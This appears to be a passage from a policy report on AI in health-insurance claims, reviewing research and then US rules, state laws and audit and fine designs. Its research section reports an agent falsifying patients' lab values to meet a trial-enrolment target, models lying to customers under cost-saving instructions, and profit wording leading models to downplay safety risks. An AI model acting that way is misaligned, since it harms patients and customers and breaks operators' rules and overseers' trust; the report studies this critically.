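The profit search started from a policy that already relied on upcoding, so the search didn't introduce it. The simulated teams also follow formulas that the researchers wrote, so the results depend on those assumptions and don't show what real hospitals would do. The more useful finding may be that, in a separate test, more frequent audits reduced upcoding but the teams then favored simpler patients. A regulator who looked only at billing would have missed that change in patient selection.

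*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios, 19 of which concerned health care and drug research. The models were given files, software tools, a performance target and rules they had to obey. A panel of AI judges found deliberate violations in between 0 percent of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) and 62.8 percent (Grok 4.20).

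In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The other 25 in the database had laboratory results just above the limit. Without evidence, the model MiniMax M2.7 called these values likely data entry errors and replaced them with lower ones. This is reward hacking even by the narrow definition, because the agent found the method itself and broke its operator's written rules. Software that can edit a patient's chart could presumably do the same to justify a billing code.

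However, the researchers deliberately built loopholes into some scenarios, and no person checked the judges' scores. The results also depended heavily on context. In two nearly identical data-analysis tasks, models cheated in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal. These numbers are therefore a poor basis for predicting how often a model would cheat on insurance claims.

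*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes health-insurance claims as one of eight kinds of customer service. The researchers first checked that each of 18 models knew what the customer was owed, so a later false statement was unlikely to be a mistake. The model then talked to a simulated customer under one of three sets of private instructions.

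| Private instructions | Conversations with a false claim |
|---|---|
| Resolve the request accurately | At most 2.1% for any model reported |
| Avoid a costly outcome for the company | 24–25% on average |
| Deny what the customer is owed and give a false reason | About 69% on average |

The averages combine very different results from different models. With only the incentive, GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in more than half of the conversations. The word "incentive" also understates the pressure on the agent. In the refund cases, the instructions told it to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". The paper doesn't report a separate average for health insurance.

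Among the models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18 percent of the time with a skeptical customer and 58 percent with a trusting one. Real people may behave differently, but the result is worrying for insurance, where few patients challenge a denial.

The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to favor either the company or the customer. One method of training it to favor the customer reduced lying from 51 to 40 percent. Training it to favor the company had no clear effect, but this is only weakly reassuring because the training was brief and the model had few examples to learn from. Under the main scoring method, only 10 percent of the practice conversations ended as the company wanted.

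Insurers' instructions are likely to be much milder than an order to avoid paying by any means. But So (2026) reports in *The Profit Alignment Problem* that ordinary business language can still change a model's judgment. Eight models reviewed reports of ambiguous safety problems at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Some received an extra paragraph asking them to maximize profit and warning them against raising too many concerns or too few. That paragraph raised the share of answers dismissing the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share recommending that the board be told from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. A similar instruction to put safety first had almost no effect.

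The models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger more than 99 percent of the time, so they hadn't overlooked it. They also rated the same problem as less severe when their instructions mentioned profit. If this carries over to insurance, a reviewing assistant that an insurer tells to control costs might judge borderline patients to be healthier than it otherwise would, even without instructions to refuse them. But the evidence from health care is weak. In a smaller test there, the share of dismissive answers rose from 52.5 to 58.3 percent, or about 7 more answers out of 120, which could easily be chance.

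People who talk to a model directly may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favored sponsored products and found that a short instruction from the user removed this preference, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Patients can't do this with an insurer's review software, because they never see its instructions or add their own.

These experiments make it more plausible that future claims software could hack its reward without help, but they don't show that any insurer's or hospital's software has done so. A direct test would have a language model code charts that independent doctors had already coded, once under neutral instructions and once under instructions to increase revenue. Researchers would then count the unsupported codes it added and the valid ones it missed. Most of the expense would be the doctors' time, since the computing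 would cost little (So's main experiment takes about $123 to repeat).

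## Rules and audits that have been tried

Regulators rarely test insurers' software directly. Most of their rules limit the grounds for a denial and who can issue one, or require insurers to publish figures. According to KFF, few federal standards deal specifically with AI in these decisions, so patients depend largely on general rules that apply whether a person or a program makes a mistake.

### What a denial may be based on

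The main federal rule covers all Medicare Advantage plans. CMS issued it in April 2023, and it took effect in January 2024. A plan must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Where Medicare's criteria are incomplete, the plan can add its own, but it must publish them with supporting evidence and show that their benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harm to patients, including harm from delays.

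CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, a February 2024 memo to insurers, applies the rule to algorithms. Insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but they can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the criteria. AI also can't change the published criteria over time. If a patient qualifies for the kind of facility her doctor ordered, the insurer can't send her somewhere cheaper. The Inspector General had found that this was a common problem.

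Under this rule, an insurer could not defend ending Frances Walter's coverage on the 17th day by pointing to nH Predict's forecast of 16.6 days. But because of the word "alone", a physician can look at the forecast, give another reason for the denial and appear to comply. The memo also doesn't cover staff targets like naviHealth's or the threshold that determines which requests an approval model sends to reviewers.

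CMS enforces the rule through audits. According to its *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, CMS audited 36 companies that year, which together covered 87.6 percent of Medicare Advantage members, and found that they "generally adhered" to Medicare's national and local coverage criteria. But auditors also found that some reviewers had overlooked clinical information that supported approval, and that a system error had caused some mistaken denials. CMS cautioned against drawing conclusions from the first year. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes and other providers, emphasized that patients still faced delays.

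The rule had probably not solved the problem by June 2024, when insurers still overturned nearly all the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealthcare denied 71 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals that month, compared with 84 percent in 2022. This may be an improvement, but the 2024 figure covers only one month.

The 2024 audits led to seven fines totaling about $435,000, all for mistakes with prescription drug coverage. Older financial audits led to seven more, mostly for overcharging members. None of the 14 fines was for wrongly refusing medical care. By the earlier estimate, an insurer saves about $13,300 by wrongly denying skilled nursing care, so 33 such denials would save about as much as the seven fines from the 2024 audits cost.

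A contract dispute reduced the number of audits in 2025. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* lists 14 fines totaling $1.54 million, including $48,869 for UnitedHealth. Again, none were for refusing medical care. CMS also advised insurers to give reviewers complete records so that reviewers don't deny care "based only on abbreviated summaries of medical records". That advice would apply to software that picks out evidence for reviewers, though CMS doesn't say whether software wrote any of the summaries.

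CMS has proposed collecting yearly data on insurers' own criteria and creating a dedicated audit procedure, according to Mondaq's *CMS Proposes Protocols for Enhanced Oversight of Medicare Part C*. CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)* includes complaints that insurers still make their criteria hard to find. CMS replied that changing the policy was outside the proposal's scope. The Trump administration declined to finalize rules proposed in 2024 on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI.

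### Who may deny care

California's SB 1120, which its sponsor calls the Physicians Make Decisions Act, became law in September 2024. It bars AI tools from deciding whether care is medically necessary but lets insurers use them during a review (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, 2024). The law applies before, during and after care. The tools must take account of the patient's own circumstances, and state agencies can inspect them (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026).

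Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. By April 2026, KFF had counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions, Digital Health Insights reported. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) later counted more than a dozen, including seven with new laws that year. This table also draws on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

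| State | Takes effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 2026 | A clinician must consider the patient's history and the doctor's recommendation before a denial |
| Iowa | July 2026 | AI can do the first review but can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care |
| Alabama | October 2026 | Insurers must disclose their use of AI and certify each year that they monitor its accuracy |
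| Colorado | January 2027 | Insurers must audit AI for accuracy, and a qualified professional must review denials |
| Georgia | January 2027 | A clinician must take part in any denial, and AI can't override her judgment |
| Utah | January 2027 | Reviewers must use independent medical judgment, and insurers must publish denial statistics |
| Illinois | January 2028 | A person must review every decision to pay a claim at a lower level than billed |

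Most of these laws would do little about a process like Cigna's PxDx if regulators accepted any clinician's signature as a decision, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds would count as a human reviewer. Washington's law is stronger because it lists what the reviewer must consider, and nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But a regulator would still need records of how long reviewers spent on each case and which documents they opened.

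Bans on AI-only denials also don't limit how high a company sets its approval threshold, which EviCore's former employees called "the dial". A company could raise it, have clinicians make all the additional denials, and still comply with these laws.

Inspection powers could be more useful here. The Texas insurance commissioner can examine an automated system at any time. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin from state insurance regulators. The bulletin says regulators can ask insurers and their vendors how they develop, test and use AI. A regulator could use these powers to request a record of every change to the approval threshold, including who ordered it and how many denials followed.

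So far, little public evidence shows that these laws have reduced wrongful denials. Most are new, and three of the seven in the table don't take effect until January 2027. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* notes that large insurers can easily afford state fines.

In September 2026 Connecticut announced rules on AI for its state employees' health plans, and its comptroller wants lawmakers to apply similar rules to all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). California then enacted more than twenty further AI laws, three of which affect health care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

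### What insurers must disclose

The federal reporting rule, part of a January 2024 regulation that CMS discusses in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Since 2026 these insurers have had to publish yearly figures, including the share of requests they approve, deny and approve after an appeal, and how long decisions take.

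Insurers can combine all medical services in one denial rate, which can hide much higher rates for particular services. In 2022 Humana's denial rate for post-acute care was more than 16 times its overall rate, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The Subcommittee recommended that CMS collect figures for each kind of service and audit insurers whose denial rates rise notably. Maryland adopted a similar idea in 2026. Its insurers must report denials every quarter, and the state's insurance commissioner can investigate significant increases. The commissioner should look at denials per member as well as the denial rate, since CVS's skilled nursing denials per member rose by about 20 percent while its rate hardly changed. Looking only for increases would also miss an insurer whose denials had been too high for years.

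Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of denials that AI "aided". That figure could be misleading. Suppose software approves 7,000 of 10,000 requests and sends the rest to doctors, who refuse 600 without seeing its scores. The insurer might report that AI aided none of those denials, although the software chose which requests could be denied. Another insurer, whose denials could easily be more accurate, might report 100 percent because its reviewers use AI to find the right page in a record.

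Since January 2026, the same regulation has required insurers to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. A reviewer who is running out of time can meet the time limit by denying a request because a document is missing. Regulators should check whether such denials increase near the deadline.

### Patients the rules don't reach

State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself. The federal employee benefits law, ERISA, governs these plans, which cover most workers with insurance through an employer. State rules generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage either. About 90 million people are in state-regulated plans, according to Stateline.

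ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF reports that regulators have not explained what this means for AI. The general standard can still work. The Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need, and the company settled by setting up a fund to compensate patients. The case may not have involved AI, which is a good reason to write rules about the review itself as well as the technology.

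The *Lokken* case showed that Medicare Advantage patients can sue on few grounds beyond their contract with the insurer. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* adds that the documents UnitedHealth must hand over will not be public, although the litigation may still reveal something about how nH Predict works.

The federal government may also weaken the state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The administration later asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers "cumbersome" but keep general laws against fraud and consumer harm. Laws on insurers' use of AI could fit either category. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override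 state law by itself, but that the threat of a federal lawsuit still pressures states.

There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, provided it is strong. A company that operates in twenty states may face twenty sets of forms and deadlines, and patients would find one set of rights easier to understand. As of May 2026, Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in health care, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The proposed funding ban on WISeR would not affect private insurers.

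Voluntary promises have not solved the problem. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions. Less than a year later, some declined to sign an update to the pledge (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*).

### A stronger audit

None of these rules shows how many denials are wrong. CMS has physicians reread some denied requests during its audits, but it doesn't publish an error rate. In a better audit, the regulator would draw 400 denials at random from a list of every denial an insurer made in a year, including decisions to end a stay and denials that nobody appealed.

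If 13 percent of the 400 were wrong, the standard error would be

√(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The insurer's true error rate would probably be between 10 and 16 percent. If it made 34,000 denials that year, between about 3,300 and 5,500 of them would be wrong.

The regulator would mix the 400 denials with 200 approved requests and remove the insurer's decision and the software's output from every file. Two doctors with the right expertise would separately judge whether each patient met the coverage criteria, using only the records the insurer had at the time. A third doctor would settle disagreements. The doctors would then look at any records that arrived later, to separate bad judgment from missing paperwork. Including approvals keeps the doctors from assuming every file was a denial and shows how often the insurer pays for unnecessary care.

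The doctors will make mistakes too. If they caught every wrongful denial but also marked 5 percent of the correct ones as wrongful, a measured error rate of 13 percent would mean a true rate of about 8 percent. The regulator could estimate this bias by including some cases with clear answers.

For each request, the insurer would also have to supply the software's score, the approval threshold that day and the time the reviewer spent. Suppose the insurer had raised the threshold from 75 to 95 percent. The software would have approved every request scoring between those numbers under the old threshold. The auditors could sample 200 denials from that range and 200 from below it. If the true error rates were 26 percent in the first group and 13 percent in the second, the audit would very likely detect the difference, and the regulator would know that the new threshold had led to many wrongful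 denials.

Comparing services also takes more cases. If the original 400 denials were split equally among eight services, each would have only 50, with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The regulator should take extra cases from expensive services, such as inpatient rehabilitation, and weight the results when calculating the overall rate.

The last step would be to follow patients for about six months, using insurance claims and death records, to see whether they returned to the hospital, received the care later or died. At a 13 percent error rate, the audit would identify only 52 wrongly denied patients, too few to detect anything but a large difference in deaths. To detect smaller differences, researchers would have to compare much larger groups of similar patients, such as those whose cases went to strict reviewers and those whose cases went to lenient ones.

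If two doctors each spent 45 minutes on every one of the 600 files at $150 an hour, their time would cost $135,000. An insurer saves about that much from ten wrongful skilled nursing denials. Auditing all 19 companies in the Inspector General's study would cost about $2.6 million a year, not counting the extra cases and the follow-up.

Some people have suggested that the Food and Drug Administration review insurers' algorithms before insurers use them, as it does with AI in medical devices. This review could catch forecasts that are inaccurate from the start. It would be less useful against thresholds or staff targets that managers change later, so it would not replace regular audits.

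### Fines, pay and billing codes

An audit would have more effect if wrongful denials cost insurers money. Let *C* be the cost of the care, *F* the fine for a wrongful denial, and *p* the chance that the patient qualifies for the care. If the insurer pays the fine for every wrongful denial and nobody appeals, refusing saves money only when

*C* > *p* × *F*, or equivalently *p* < *C*/*F*.

A fine equal to the cost of the care would be too small, because an insurer would still gain on average by refusing any patient who might not qualify. With a fine of twice the cost, the insurer would gain on average only by refusing patients who probably did not qualify. At ten times the cost, it would lose on average by refusing anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of qualifying, so it would pay for a lot of unnecessary care. Twice the cost, or $32,000 for a $16,000 nursing stay, seems a sensible starting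 point.

An audit of 400 denials out of 34,000 would find only about one wrongful denial in 85. If the regulator fined the insurer only for those, each fine would have to be about $2.7 million to have the same effect as fining it $32,000 for every wrongful denial. Applying the sample's error rate to all 34,000 denials would be more practical. At an error rate of 13 percent, fines of $32,000 each would total about $141 million, or $106 million if the regulator used the low end of the range. CMS already bases most of its fines on the number of members affected. Insurers would probably sue over this method, as Humana did over audits of diagnosis codes.

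Medicare Advantage insurers must spend at least 85 percent of their premium revenue on care, which limits what they can gain from denials. CMS stops new enrollment in any contract that fails this test three years in a row. But the rule only constrains insurers close to the limit. An insurer with $1 billion in revenue that spends 88 percent on care could deny another $30 million of care before reaching the limit.

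Regulators could also ban insurers and contractors from judging reviewers by denials, days of care or savings. The same ban should cover the coordinators who prepare cases, since naviHealth's length-of-stay target applied to them. KFF's list of the main themes in state AI laws doesn't include reviewers' pay or performance targets. Insurers could instead evaluate reviewers by how often independent doctors agreed with their decisions, counting wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials, and pay contractors a flat fee for each review. The conflict of interest would remain, because the company would still keep the savings and reviewers would know it, but a nurse would no longer risk her job by approving an extra week of care.

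The equivalent remedy for diagnosis codes is to require any insurer or hospital that searches charts for missing codes to also check the submitted codes against the same charts and withdraw any that the charts do not support. Auditors should also sample charts that the software ranked too low for anyone to read. Insurers might review fewer charts if they could no longer profit from searching only for missing codes, and some real diagnoses would then go unrecorded.

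### Slower decisions and unnecessary care

These rules mostly restrict denials, so insurers could still approve requests instantly, though they can argue that more careful review would slow everything down. If doctors spent ten more minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the extra work would take about 340 full-time doctors and cost roughly $100 million, or $3 per member. Some patients would wait longer for an answer unless insurers hired enough reviewers. If the extra time led to more approvals, many patients would get their care sooner than through an appeal.

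A bigger concern is that insurers would approve more unnecessary care if denials became riskier for them. Some patients would receive back injections or surgery that did them no good, and premiums might rise. CMS (2023) restricted prior authorization but, in the same rule, defended it as a way to contain costs and protect patients from care they do not need. Some of Medicare's prior authorization programs have cut spending without signs of harm. Insurers would still have a reason to refuse unnecessary care, because they pay for it.

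The 200 approved requests in each audit would help regulators weigh wrongful denials against unnecessary approvals. If wrongful denials fell from 13 to 6 percent of denials while unnecessary approvals rose from 4 to 5 percent of approvals, the effect on patients and costs would depend on how many requests of each kind there were. An insurer with 100,000 requests and 10,000 denials would make 700 fewer wrongful denials and about 900 more unnecessary approvals. That would probably be a good trade if the denials were for nursing stays and most of the approvals were for scans, but a much worse one if most of the approvals were for risky surgery.
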